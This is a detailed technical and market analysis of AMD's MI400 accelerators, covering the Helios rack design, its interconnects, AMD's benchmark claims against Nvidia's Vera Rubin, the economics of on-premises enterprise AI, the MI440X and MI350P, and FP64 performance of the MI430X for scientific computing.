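For jobs that don't need all 72 GPUs in a rack, AMD's software can split the rack into smaller isolated groups called vPods, according to ServerNews' *AMD запустила стоечную платформу Helios AI с 72 Instinct MI455X* (2026), so one rack can run a training job and several inference services side by side. But a company that only ever needed groups of eight GPUs would be paying for switches and cables it didn't use, which is the technical case for also selling a smaller system.

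### Inside the Helios rack

Helios is a reference design that AMD gives to server makers so they can build and sell their own versions. Its frame follows Open Rack Wide, a standard that Meta developed and submitted to the Open Compute Project, which shares data-center hardware designs. The frame is twice the usual width and about 2.1 meters high (44 rack units of 48 millimeters each). The extra width allows larger trays, each with more power and cooling.

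The Venice CPUs in the 18 compute trays have 256 cores each, or 4,608 in total. They feed data to the GPUs and run ordinary programs. Six more trays hold the switches for the scale-up network, with nine compute trays above them and nine below to keep the copper cables short.

AMD had also planned to give each GPU up to a terabyte of slower memory. Shan and colleagues report that this memory is no longer in the design, and believe a shortage of memory chips is the reason.

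AMD gives no power figure for the Helios rack on its MI400 product page. ServeTheHome estimates that it uses more than 245 kilowatts, which works out to about 3.4 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the CPUs, switches and other parts. Many existing data centers were built for racks of 10 or 20 kilowatts. Removing 245 kilowatts of heat with air that warms by 10 °C would take about 20 cubic meters of air per second through a single rack. Water warming by the same amount would need a flow of about 6 liters per second, so Helios uses liquid cooling. The building must have the pipes, pumps and power supply to support it.

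### The two networks

Each MI455X has 72 scale-up lanes that each carry 200 gigabits per second in each direction, for a total of 14.4 terabits, or 1.8 terabytes, per second each way. Six lanes connect each GPU to each of the rack's 12 switches, so data can travel between any two GPUs through a single switch. If one switch fails, each GPU loses a twelfth of its bandwidth but can still reach every other GPU.

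The switches are Broadcom's Tomahawk 6, a standard product. Helios uses 432 of each switch's 512 lanes and leaves the rest idle because Broadcom didn't design the chip for groups of 72 GPUs. Nvidia makes its own switch chips, and their capacity divides evenly among 72 GPUs.

The scale-up network has 10,368 pairs of copper wires, and at these speeds the signal weakens over even a short cable. Shan and colleagues estimate that up to 85% of the links need retimers, chips that receive a weakened signal and send on a clean copy. That comes to more than 550 retimers per rack. They add cost, use power and need tuning during assembly, whereas Nvidia's equivalent cabling is passive.

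Shan and colleagues also criticize the loose cables inside the trays, each of which can fail or slow assembly. Nvidia had similar trouble with its previous racks and removed these cables from Vera Rubin's compute trays, but it announced the change too late for AMD to do the same. In July, Shan and colleagues described Helios production as slow and reported reliability problems in the scale-up wiring. They still rate the chip itself as the most advanced yet manufactured.

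Each GPU can have up to three of AMD's Vulcano network cards for traffic between racks, each carrying 800 gigabits per second. The cards send the packets of one transfer over many routes at once, so that a few very large transfers don't crowd onto the same cable while others sit unused. The packets may arrive out of order, and the receiving card writes each one directly to its place in GPU memory and requests only the missing ones again. Shan and colleagues describe a cluster of 131,000 MI455Xs that would need 6,144 switches for this network alone.

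In its July statement on Helios, AMD (2026) claimed that the rack has 50% more scale-out bandwidth than Nvidia's competing 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. AMD's total of 43 terabytes per second for Helios assumes three network cards per GPU. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to install two, which would give the rack 29 terabytes per second, about the same as Nvidia's by AMD's comparison.

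### From one GPU to the rack total

AMD's rack figures are the figures for one GPU multiplied by 72 and then rounded. The network figures count both directions.

| | One MI455X | Multiplied by 72 | AMD's figure for Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FP4 | 40 petaFLOPS | 2,880 petaFLOPS | 2.9 exaFLOPS |
| Peak FP8 | 20 petaFLOPS | 1,440 petaFLOPS | 1.4 exaFLOPS |
| Memory | 432 GB | 31,104 GB | 31 TB |
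| Memory bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s | 1.7 PB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s | 260 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, three cards | 0.6 TB/s | 43 TB/s | 43 TB/s |

Each GPU reads its own 432 GB of the rack's 31 terabytes of memory at 23.3 terabytes per second, but it receives data from other GPUs in the rack at no more than 1.8 terabytes per second, about a thirteenth of that speed. Software therefore has to keep most of the data each GPU needs in that GPU's own memory. Expert parallelism does this by sending tokens to the GPUs that hold the experts, instead of moving the experts.

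AMD gave the rack's memory bandwidth as 1.4 petabytes per second in January and 1.7 in July, though the number of GPUs and memory stacks did not change. Converge Digest's *AMD lays out full stack vision for AI infrastructure* gives the earlier specification of 19.6 terabytes per second per GPU, or 1,411 for the rack's 72 GPUs. Each GPU has 12 memory stacks with 2,048 data connections each, so reaching the newer 23.3 terabytes per second per GPU requires each connection to carry about 7.6 gigabits per second instead of 6.4.

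The change puts AMD ahead of Nvidia in memory bandwidth. In November 2025 AMD described the two companies' racks as equal on this measure, according to TweakTown. Nvidia's current figure for its Rubin GPU is 22 terabytes per second. AMD's earlier figure of 19.6 would have been 11% lower, and its new figure of 23.3 is 6% higher. Nvidia gets close with only eight memory stacks by running each connection at 10.7 gigabits per second. Shan and colleagues say memory makers at first struggled to reach this speed, which held back Rubin's production for a time.

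### Ethernet inside the rack

AMD's scale-up links use UALink over Ethernet. UALink is an open standard that lets one accelerator read and write another's memory directly. Switches built for UALink were not ready in time for Helios, so AMD packs UALink messages into Ethernet frames, the units of data that ordinary network switches handle.

Shilov (2026) warned in *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* that Ethernet's downsides could hold back performance. One downside is that each standard Ethernet frame adds 38 bytes of addressing, error checking and spacing. If a frame carries 128 bytes of useful data, those 38 bytes take up 23% of the link's capacity. Sending R1's 7,168 numbers, at one byte each, would use under 3% of the capacity for these extra bytes, even when split into five frames. The overhead therefore depends heavily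 on message size and how well AMD's software groups messages.

Another is delay, because an Ethernet switch has to process more general addressing than one built only for accelerators. In the R1 example, an extra microsecond on each of the 116 transfers would add 0.12 milliseconds per token, less than 1% of the 15-millisecond average allowed by MLPerf's interactive test for R1. Congestion could add a longer delay. A layer can't finish until the last expert's result has arrived, so one late packet can hold up the whole group.

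AMD responds, according to ServerNews, that every pair of GPUs in Helios is only one switch apart, which reduces delay and makes congestion easier to control. AMD also divides each GPU's connection into 18 independent links, and the system reroutes data if one fails. This is a good response to concerns based on ordinary Ethernet networks, where data may cross several switches. It is less persuasive in a comparison with Nvidia, whose rack also has a single layer of switches, and ServerNews reports no measured delay to support it.

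AMD also promotes Ethernet as an open standard that lets customers choose among suppliers. Shan and colleagues say only Broadcom sells a switch chip that is fast enough, so customers have little choice for now. That may change if other companies produce suitable switches.

### AMD's July estimates against Vera Rubin

In its July statement, AMD claimed 15% more peak FP4 performance, 50% more memory and 6% more memory bandwidth than Vera Rubin NVL72. The memory figures compare whole racks, but the 15% figure compares single GPUs. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute*, objected that this lead doesn't carry over proportionally to the whole rack.

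On paper, the MI455X's lead in FP4 compute carries over to the rack because both racks have 72 GPUs. That lead depends on AMD's choice to compare against Rubin's "dense" FP4 rate, about 35 petaFLOPS per GPU. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaFLOPS for inference, with the help of hardware compression, and by that measure Vera Rubin would be ahead. Neither peak figure is a good guide to how many tokens a rack produces.

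In its keynote slides, AMD claimed advantages over Nvidia of 15%, 12% and 10% in tokens per GPU at three levels of reply speed. AMD modelled its results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model, with inputs of 32,000 tokens and outputs of 8,000. The Nvidia figures were also modelled rather than measured.

In its launch release, AMD (2026) also claimed "up to 30% more tokens per dollar". The comparison used the same model and text lengths, with estimated output and projected hourly rental prices. If Helios produces 10% to 15% more tokens, it has to cost roughly 12% to 15% less per GPU-hour to reach 30%. More than half of the claimed advantage therefore depends on price, and would disappear if Nvidia lowered its prices or if Helios rented for more than AMD expected.

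### The October inference test

AMD published its first measurement against Vera Rubin in November. In October, its laboratory ran DeepSeek-R1 on the MI455X in an MLPerf-style offline test and recorded 21,333 tokens per second per GPU. AMD compared this with Nvidia's official MLPerf 6.1 result for Vera Rubin NVL72, which was 1,183,327 tokens per second for the whole rack, or 16,435 per GPU. AMD's figure is 30% higher. This is a difference in speed, separate from the 30% per dollar figure from July.

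Nvidia also published results with limits on response time, which AMD has no counterpart for.

| DeepSeek-R1 test | Limit on first token | Limit per later token | Vera Rubin, tokens/s per GPU | MI455X, tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | None | 16,435 | 21,333 (AMD's own test) |
| Server | 2 seconds | 80 milliseconds | 16,332 | Not published |
| Interactive | 1.5 seconds | 15 milliseconds | 9,066 | Not published |

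The offline test is a fair measure of bulk work, such as summarizing a million documents overnight. It doesn't measure how fast a single user gets an answer, and the missing interactive results can't be calculated from it. Vera Rubin kept 55% of its offline speed in the interactive test, and Nvidia's previous rack, the GB300, kept 38%. If the MI455X kept 38%, it would fall behind Vera Rubin at about 8,200 tokens per second. If it kept 55%, it would stay well ahead.

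The test also provides little evidence about the benefit of a 72-GPU domain. The results for Qwen3-VL suggest that eight-GPU servers do almost as well per GPU as racks when there are no deadlines. For DeepSeek-R1, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs reached 7,364 tokens per second per GPU offline, slightly more than the 7,261 reached by racks with the closely related GB200. AMD would need a good interactive result to support the main technical argument for Helios.

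Peddie adds that AMD ran the test itself and did not submit it to MLPerf, where other companies can inspect and challenge a result. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that AMD's large entry in the official September round used 512 of the older MI355X accelerators. Peddie advises buyers to check the numerical precision and software used in both tests before applying the result to their own work.

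The timing also favoured AMD. Nvidia's result was a preview submission, a category for systems not yet generally available, and AMD made its measurement at least two weeks after MLPerf published that result. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports that software alone improved the company's results by up to 1.6 times between versions 6.0 and 6.1, more than the gap between the two racks. AMD's software for the MI455X is also new and likely to improve.

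The 30% lead is larger than expected from the hardware specifications. Peak arithmetic speed probably explains little of it. R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so 21,333 tokens per second require about 1.6 petaFLOPS, or 4% of the MI455X's FP4 peak. Even if processing the prompts and the earlier text doubled that, the chip would use less than a tenth of its peak. Memory is a more likely explanation, because having 50% more lets each GPU work on more requests at once.

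AMD gave memory bandwidth as another reason. In July it had claimed that Helios had 6% more than Vera Rubin. In November it claimed 20% more, along with more scale-up bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила ускорители Instinct MI450X с уменьшенным объёмом памяти* (2026). The MI455X's bandwidth was still 23.3 terabytes per second, so the new claim implies about 19.4 for each Rubin GPU instead of 22. AMD may have been comparing Helios with the system that Nvidia tested. If that system's memory ran below its full specification, a finished Vera Rubin rack could close part of the gap.

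## On-premises enterprise AI and the MI440X

Part of the MI440X's appeal is that a company could keep its data private. Owning the server helps with that, though less directly than "on-premises" suggests.

### Location, operation and access

On-premises AI runs on equipment in the user's own data center instead of a cloud provider's. The term refers only to the equipment's location, and common arrangements differ in who operates it and who can read the data.

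| Arrangement | Where the machine stands | Who operates it | Who could read the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company runs its own server | Its own building | Its own staff | Its own administrators |
| A company rents space for its own server | The landlord's data center | Its own staff | Its own administrators |
| A cloud provider installs equipment at the customer's site | The customer's building | The provider | Possibly the provider's administrators |
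| Ordinary cloud | The provider's building | The provider | Possibly the provider's administrators |
| A company's own server passes hard questions to an outside model | Both sites | Both parties | The outside operator, for those questions |

A company that rents space for its own server has nearly as much control over it as one that keeps the server on its own premises. But if a cloud provider runs the on-premises server, the company may have hardly more control than it would in the ordinary cloud.

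Companies that sell access to the most capable models usually don't release their parameters, so a business that wants to keep everything in-house has to use a model it can download, such as DeepSeek-R1. Running one doesn't always require a data center. In February, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2025 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call*, Lisa Su described the Ryzen AI Halo, a small desktop system with 128 GB of memory that can hold models of up to 200 billion parameters.

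### The case for keeping data in-house

The usual argument for on-premises AI starts with confidentiality. A model has to process a contract or a patient's record in readable form, so whoever controls the machine could in principle copy it. Cloud providers agree by contract not to look at customers' data or train on it, which gives the customer a legal claim after a breach but doesn't physically prevent one. Ordinary encryption protects data on disks and in transit, but the processor has to decrypt the data before using it. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for large models.

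Confidential computing tries to close this gap in hardware:

1. The processor encrypts the memory of the customer's program with a key that the cloud operator's software cannot read. The accelerator shields its own memory, and the two encrypt the traffic between them.
2. The processor produces a signed report of the hardware and software that are running.
3. The customer checks the signature, and only then sends the key that unlocks the data.

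The customer no longer has to trust the cloud provider's administrators, but still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program that reads the data. The protection is also weaker against someone who can attach equipment to the server, a risk that a locked room in the company's own building reduces. But many companies protect their own servers badly. A large cloud provider may install security updates faster than a small IT department, so moving data in-house can replace a small risk from the provider with a larger one from outside attackers.

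For the MI400 family, AMD (2026) lists secure boot, which checks the startup software for tampering, and encrypted links between GPUs. Both would be useful on-premises as well as in the cloud.

Regulation justifies running AI on premises in fewer cases than sales material often suggests. The EU's data protection law lets a company give personal data to a cloud provider under a suitable contract, with further conditions if the data leaves the EU. American health-privacy rules also let hospitals use cloud providers that accept certain obligations. The argument is strong where a rule or a client forbids any outside processing, as on some defense networks. It is also reasonable where the customer worries about access by the provider's home government. A 2018 American law lets US authorities order American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Encryption with keys that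 only the customer holds would make such an order less effective, but the problem of protecting data in use would remain.

The cost per hour of use depends mostly on how busy the server is. In a planning guide for businesses, dated 4 August, AMD (2026) estimated that a server with eight MI350P cards, accelerators that fit into ordinary servers, would cost $327,238, or about $82,000 a year over four years. If the server and its cooling used 10 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would add about $9,000 a year. Running around the clock, the server would then cost about $1.30 per card per hour.

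If a cloud provider charged $3 per hour for a similar card (an assumed price), owning would be cheaper than renting once the cards were busy about 43% of the time. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year and looks after ten such servers adds about 20 cents per card-hour, which raises the break-even point to about 50%. An engineer who looks after only one server adds more than $2 per card-hour, which would make renting cheaper even at full use. Ownership therefore best suits a company with steady demand and an IT department that already runs many servers. Su said in February that the number of large businesses using AMD's server CPUs on their own premises had more than doubled in 2025, so AMD at least has customers of this kind.

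AMD's example of a business that controls its AI costs is the telecom company AT&T, which runs its models on AMD accelerators in Microsoft's cloud rather than on-premises. AT&T sends each task to the cheapest suitable model, which cuts costs by as much as 80% according to AMD's guide, using a figure AT&T supplied. Most of the saving would presumably be available on-premises too, because it comes from using smaller models.

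AT&T's system has processed more than a trillion tokens. In MLPerf's offline test, eight of Nvidia's B200s running DeepSeek-R1 reached 7,364 tokens per second per GPU, a rate at which a single eight-GPU server would produce a trillion tokens in about 196 days. The comparison is rough because AT&T's total probably includes input tokens, which take less computation to process, and its users expect prompt answers. Still, it suggests that a few eight-GPU servers could handle the work of a very large company.

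For most office work, latency, the delay before a reply, is the weakest of the common reasons to run AI on-premises. Light in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a data center 1,000 kilometers away adds at least 10 milliseconds to a round trip. A person reading a chatbot's answer waits those extra milliseconds only once, at the start, and won't notice. An AI agent running in that data center would lose at least a second if it queried a database in the company's building 100 times, one query at a time. A production-line machine that has to react within a few milliseconds needs a computer nearby, but such a task rarely requires eight data-center accelerators.

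### What AMD disclosed about the MI440X

In January AMD promised that the MI440X's "compact" server, which has eight GPUs and one Venice CPU, would integrate "seamlessly into existing infrastructure". AMD intended the MI440X for training, inference and fine-tuning, which is the further training of an existing model on a company's own material.

In addition to the memory and peak speeds, AMD left out the chip's and server's power consumption, the cooling method, the speed of the links among the eight GPUs, the price and the release date. Buyers could not judge from the announcement whether the server would fit their data centers. "Existing infrastructure" might mean only that the server fits a standard-width rack, unlike the double-wide Helios. It might also mean that the building needs no new wiring or pipes, which is much harder to achieve.

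The MI440X server was to have one CPU for eight GPUs, while Helios has one for every four. In May, on AMD's first-quarter results call (AMD, 2026), Su told analysts that AI systems had traditionally used one CPU for every four or eight GPUs, but that software agents were pushing the ratio closer to one to one. Agents run programs, search databases and call other software, which is work for CPUs. A business could run its agents on other servers nearby, but it would need to include those servers when working out how much power and space the system takes.

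### Power and cooling in an ordinary server room

A rack can use only as much power as its circuit supplies. A common American three-phase circuit of 208 volts and 30 amperes delivers about 10.8 kilowatts, but the usual safety rule allows only 80% of that, or 8.6 kilowatts, for equipment that runs continuously. Many racks have a second such circuit, but it is often a backup that must be able to carry the whole load alone, so it adds no usable power.

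In the previous generation, the MI350X is rated at 1,000 watts and the MI355X at 1,400, so eight use 8 or 11.2 kilowatts, not counting the CPUs, memory, network cards and fans. A whole MI355X server might use about 15 kilowatts. One of Supermicro's air-cooled servers from the same generation has six 6,600-watt power supplies. Four are active and two are spare, which gives it a capacity of 26.4 kilowatts. Designers leave room for brief peaks, so the server should normally use much less than that.

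Eight MI350P cards, at 600 watts each, draw 4.8 kilowatts. With two CPUs of the model AMD used in its tests and an allowance for the other components, the server would need about 7 kilowatts.

| Rack circuit | Continuous power | Servers with eight MI350Ps, at 7 kW | Servers with eight MI355Xs, at 15 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 V three-phase, 30 A (US) | 8.6 kW | 1 | 0 |
| 208 V three-phase, 60 A (US) | 17.3 kW | 2 | 1 |
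| 400 V three-phase, 32 A (Europe) | 22.2 kW | 3 | 1 |

A careful electrician might require a circuit sized for the full 26.4 kilowatts of the Supermicro server's active power supplies, and none of the three circuits would be large enough.

The room also has to remove the heat. If the air warms by 10 °C, removing 15 kilowatts takes a flow of about 1.2 cubic meters per second, and removing 7 kilowatts takes about 0.6. A room built for 5-kilowatt racks can supply about 0.4 cubic meters per second to each rack. A common solution is to leave the neighboring racks empty and give their air to the AI server, which works well for one or two machines but becomes expensive for twenty.

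A compact server is not necessarily easier to house, because it concentrates heat in a smaller part of the rack. Dell makes a liquid-cooled model with eight MI355Xs that is only three rack units (about 13 centimeters) high, according to HotHardware's *Dell Announces PowerEdge AI Servers Fueled By AMD Instinct MI355X GPUs*. Fourteen would fit in a standard 42-unit rack, and their accelerators alone would use 157 kilowatts. The air-cooled servers are taller because they need large heat sinks and fans, and the extra height spreads out the heat.

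These numbers show how tight AMD's limits were, although none of them is for the MI440X itself. At the 3.4 kilowatts per GPU estimated for Helios, eight GPUs would need 27 kilowatts, more than any of the three circuits can supply. If the MI440X used the MI455X's compute dies, AMD would probably have had to run them more slowly or switch some of them off to stay within an ordinary rack's power supply. Chips use less energy per operation at lower clock speeds, so slowing the dies would reduce performance by less than it reduced power. AMD may have planned this, which would explain why it gave the chip a separate name.

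### The MI440X after January

On AMD's February earnings call, a month after the announcement, an analyst asked whether all MI455X business would come from racks or whether there would also be eight-GPU servers. According to the paraphrase in iTiger's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, AMD replied that the MI450 series had several variants, including an eight-GPU one, but that the "vast majority" of the business in 2026 would be rack-scale.

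Su mentioned neither the MI440X nor the MI430X in her prepared remarks in May. AMD has kept the MI430X, so the omission is little evidence that it dropped the MI440X. Wccftech's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs*, a report on the same call, states that the MI400 series would have two products, the MI455X and the MI430X. Wccftech may have reused AMD's description from November 2025, which closely matches its own and predates the MI440X.

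The July launch is better evidence because AMD was presenting the whole family. It named two products and wrote of "purpose-built solutions for both environments". One environment was large AI installations and the other was sovereign and scientific computing, so neither covered companies with their own server rooms. AMD's main release from the event still recommends the MI400 series for "cloud, enterprise and HPC workloads", so AMD had not given up on enterprise buyers, but it offered them no separate MI400 chip.

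One analyst firm did list the MI440X in July. NAND Research's *AMD Launches Helios Rack-Scale Platform, MI400 Series and Strong Partnerships* (2026) describes it as the third member of the family and recommends it to businesses that can't afford a Helios rack. It also gives the MI455X's memory bandwidth as nearly 20 terabytes per second, a figure AMD had just replaced with 23.3, so NAND Research was working at least partly from older material. Its entry for the MI440X adds nothing to what AMD published in January.

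AMD's August guide for businesses returned to a lineup of three products. It recommended the MI455X for the largest AI models, the MI430X for science and sovereign AI, and the MI350P for enterprises with existing data centers. It presented all three as MI400 products, although a footnote identifies the MI350P as a previous-generation CDNA 4 chip. It also described the MI430X as "already running" in supercomputers, but the chip is expected in 2027, according to AMD's product page. The guide is good evidence of which chip AMD wanted enterprises to buy, but it is too careless to establish how AMD officially defines the family.

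Later sources mention the MI440X less. In its report on AMD's August results, Jon Peddie Research names the MI455X and MI430X as the MI400 line-up. *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, an AMD product page from late August, covers those two chips in its text, but one picture label still includes the MI440X. After AMD's call on 3 November, Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*, led with the MI455X, Helios and Venice. That month AMD added the MI450X to the family, and Jon Peddie Research describes it as another part for Helios.

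AMD's MI400 product page did not list the MI440X in late November. It didn't list the MI450X either, so AMD was evidently slow to update the page, and a product's absence from it doesn't prove that AMD has dropped the product. Dell sells an on-premises AI platform with AMD and recommends servers with the older MI355X for the most demanding work.

AMD stopped promoting the MI440X sometime between February and July. It gave no reason, and did not announce in any of these documents that it had cancelled or postponed the chip. A shortage of parts is a plausible explanation. In May Su said that the largest customers' forecasts for the MI450 series exceeded AMD's initial plans, and that memory and other supplies were tight. If the MI440X used the same compute dies and HBM4 as the MI455X, each one AMD built would have used parts that could have gone into a Helios rack. Su also said that AMD had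 secured enough memory to exceed its targets, which weakens this explanation somewhat. AMD may also have concluded that an older, cheaper chip would serve most on-premises buyers well enough.

### The MI350P

In May 2026, AMD introduced the MI350P, a card that fits a standard PCIe expansion slot in a server. It has 144 GB of HBM3E, the generation of memory before HBM4, and 128 compute units, half as many as the MI350X and MI355X. Converge Digest lists the MI355X with 288 GB of memory and 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If AMD halved the bandwidth along with the memory, the MI350P reads about 4 terabytes per second.

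According to the August guide, the MI350P is air-cooled and fits "inside the power and cooling envelope of standard enterprise servers", a specific promise that AMD had not made for the MI440X. A server with eight cards needs about 7 kilowatts, so the claim is believable for many server rooms, and a company with less power can install two or four cards. A buyer can also start with a smaller purchase, since NAND Research reports a list price of $5 million to $5.5 million for a Helios rack, about 16 times AMD's estimate for the MI350P server.

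Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* gives 260 billion parameters as the largest model for a single card. In MXFP4, at 4.25 bits per parameter, such a model takes up about 138 GB and leaves 6 GB for users' text, so the card would serve very few people at a time. A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits is a more realistic choice because it leaves 74 GB free.

Larger models need several cards, and the connection between them then becomes important. A fifth-generation PCIe slot carries about 63 GB per second in each direction, against 1,800 for a GPU in Helios. AMD's guide mentions no faster direct links between MI350Ps. In the case of DeepSeek-R1, split over eight cards with tensor parallelism, the cards have to combine their results 122 times for each new token:

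- With 64 users at once, each card sends about 1.6 MB per exchange. Over PCIe the 122 exchanges take about 3 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 at the speed of Helios. Reading R1's experts from memory takes up to 11 milliseconds, so the slow links cost something but don't dominate.
- With 512 users, the exchanges take about 25 milliseconds, more than twice as long as reading the experts.

These estimates leave out the fixed delay of starting each exchange. Including it would make PCIe look worse. A group of MI350Ps suits a department running a large model, but is a poor choice for a service with thousands of users.

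Training needs more memory and data traffic than inference. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1,120 GB, nearly all of the 1,152 GB on eight MI350P cards. The cards would also need almost four seconds after every step to exchange gradients over PCIe. Most companies would instead train a small set of additional parameters and leave the original model unchanged, which takes far less memory and traffic. AMD had presented the MI440X as a chip for both training and inference, and the MI350P is least able to replace it for training.

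A server with eight MI400-generation GPUs would probably also have far more memory bandwidth than one with eight MI350Ps, which together read about 32 terabytes per second, only 37% more than a single MI455X. The true gap could be smaller, because it is unknown whether the MI440X would have had all of the MI455X's memory. The MI350P also lacks CDNA 5's finer scaling for 4-bit numbers.

AMD aimed the MI350P card at the same buyers as the MI440X and, in August, gave it the MI440X's position in a list of three. Commercially, this comes close to replacing the MI440X, although AMD did not call the MI350P a replacement. The products differ technically, since AMD designed the MI350P to add AI to ordinary servers, while the MI440X was to be a complete AI server of the newest generation.

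AMD's main claim for the card is that it produces up to 4.2 times as many tokens per dollar as "the competition". The footnote in the August guide identifies the competitor as Nvidia's H200 NVL, which predates Nvidia's Blackwell generation. AMD tested one of each card with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, at nine levels of simultaneous use. The advertised ratio is the highest of the nine, and AMD does not give the average.

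The hardware explains only part of a ratio that large. The H200 NVL reads 4.8 terabytes per second, more than the MI350P's probable 4. At 8 bits the MI350P should reach about 2.3 petaFLOPS, half of the MI350X's peak and about 1.4 times the H200 NVL's 1.7. For price to account for the rest, the H200 NVL would have to cost three times as much per card, including its share of the server. The footnote gives no price for an H200 NVL server, but it lists a server with a different Nvidia card, the RTX PRO 6000, at $265,928, which is less than AMD's estimate for its own. Differences in software probably contributed a good deal, and a buyer who used other software, or had more or fewer simultaneous users than in AMD's best case, could see a much smaller advantage. The test also used one card at a time, so it doesn't measure the effect of the slow links between cards.

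### Nvidia's enterprise servers

Nvidia sells both kinds of machine. Its H200 NVL and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition are PCIe cards that draw up to 600 watts, like the MI350P.

| | MI350P | H200 NVL | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per card | 144 GB | 141 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | About 4 TB/s (estimated) | 4.8 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s |
| Maximum power | 600 W | 600 W | 600 W |
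| Memory in an eight-card server | 1,152 GB | 1,128 GB | 768 GB |

The RTX PRO 6000 is the cheaper choice for smaller models and can also do graphics work. At the prices in AMD's footnote, an MI350P server costs 23% more than an RTX PRO 6000 server but has 50% more memory, so it costs about 18% less per gigabyte. The H200 NVL's specifications are closest to the MI350P's, and it has an advantage for models that need several cards, because bridges can link up to four of them directly at 900 GB per second, counting both directions.

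For heavier work, Nvidia offers eight-GPU servers such as the DGX B300, which uses about 14 kilowatts and, like AMD's MI355X servers, needs more than a basic rack circuit. On the day AMD presented the MI440X, Nvidia announced the HGX Rubin NVL8, an eight-GPU system for its newest generation. Nvidia's own server with that system uses liquid cooling, so a company with an air-cooled room would have to install pipes first.

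## Scientific computing, sovereign AI and the MI430X

Climate science is one of the fields AMD names for the MI430X. A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into millions of cells and stores a few numbers for each, such as temperature, pressure and the speed of the air or water. It then advances in short time steps:

1. The program compares each cell with its neighbors and works out how much air or water, heat and momentum passes between them.
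2. It subtracts these amounts from one cell and adds them to the other.
3. It starts again with the new values.

The flow in step 1 depends on small differences between large numbers, where FP32 loses accuracy, and the errors can add up. Simulating a century in five-minute steps takes about 10.5 million repetitions, and each FP32 rounding can change a value by up to 6 parts in 100 million. If every error went in the same direction, the total after a century could reach about 60%, while random errors would mostly cancel and leave about 0.02%. In FP64, errors that all went in the same direction would total only about one part in a billion.

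Slow trends are especially vulnerable to rounding errors. Deep water at 4 °C that should warm by one degree over the century gains about 0.0000001 °C per step. Near 4, neighboring FP32 numbers are about 0.0000005 apart, so each gain rounds to nothing and the water never warms. In a real model, fluctuations would allow some of the warming to register. Programmers can keep the lost remainder in a second number, but they have to find every place in the code that needs this.

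In a climate model, FP64 helps keep long-term averages and the total amounts of heat and water from drifting. It can't make the model predict the weather on a particular day in 2090, because the atmosphere is chaotic and tiny differences grow until the weather in two runs is unrelated. A forecast for next week has fewer steps and starts from imperfect measurements, which usually matter more than rounding. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its daily forecasts in FP32, according to NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS*. In a white paper, AMD calls native FP64 "non-negotiable" for HPC, which is too strong if it means every simulation.

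### Specification and dates

AMD projected "more than 200" teraFLOPS of FP64 for the MI430X in May 2026 and 288 in July. The two figures are consistent, and the first may have been cautious. The chip has the same 432 GB of memory and 23.3 terabytes per second of bandwidth as the MI455X. In May, heise wrote that first deliveries in the second half of 2026 were realistic, but AMD now expects the chip in 2027.

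AMD gave more details on 12 November. According to *AMD MI430X targets scientific computing and AI* (Peddie, 2026), each node has one Venice CPU and four MI430Xs, with a direct link between every pair of GPUs and no switch. Each GPU can send 384 GB per second to the other three combined, about a fifth of what a GPU in Helios can send within its rack.

That is enough for many simulations, because neighboring GPUs only need to exchange the cells along their shared borders. If a GPU holds a cube of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells with one FP64 value per cell, the cube takes up 8 GB, but its six faces take up only 48 MB. Reading the whole cube from memory takes about 0.34 milliseconds, and sending all six faces over these links would take about 0.13 milliseconds.

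AMD also projected that the MI430X would be 3.96 to 5.57 times as fast as the MI300A, the chip in El Capitan, on four scientific benchmarks. It measured the MI300A but based the MI430X projections on engineering models and preliminary targets for the silicon. One benchmark is High Performance Linpack (HPL), which solves a very large set of linear equations and determines the official ranking of supercomputers. Peddie notes that AMD's projection for HPL is about 66% of the chip's peak, or roughly 190 teraFLOPS.

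### The comparison with Nvidia's Rubin

AMD claims that the MI430X has 8.7 times the FP64 performance of Nvidia's Rubin GPU. This is the MI430X's 288 teraflops divided by 33 teraflops, Rubin's peak for "vector" arithmetic, in which dedicated FP64 circuits process lists of numbers. In May, the same calculation with 200 teraflops for the MI430X gave "more than six times".

Nvidia also advertises 200 teraFLOPS of FP64 matrix multiplication on Rubin, which software emulates with low-precision operations. The MI430X's figure is only 1.4 times as high. Both ratios are correct for the calculations they compare, but neither applies to a program that spends most of its time waiting for memory.

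The table gives the highest speed each chip could reach on several kinds of calculation, based on peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

| Calculation | Operations per byte read | Rubin, teraFLOPS | MI430X, teraFLOPS | MI430X advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times a list of numbers | 0.17 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 1.06 times |
| Updating a cell from its six neighbors | 0.5 | 11 | 11.7 | 1.06 times |
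| Moderately heavy arithmetic | 5 | 33 | 117 | 3.5 times |
| Very heavy arithmetic that emulation can't handle | 12.4 or more | 33 | 288 | 8.7 times |
| Large dense matrix multiplication | 12.4 or more | 200 (emulated) | 288 | 1.4 times |

In the simplest climate-model update, the MI430X would therefore be about 6% faster than Rubin, entirely because of its memory. The advantage approaches 8.7 times only in programs that do a lot of arithmetic on each number without using matrix multiplication.

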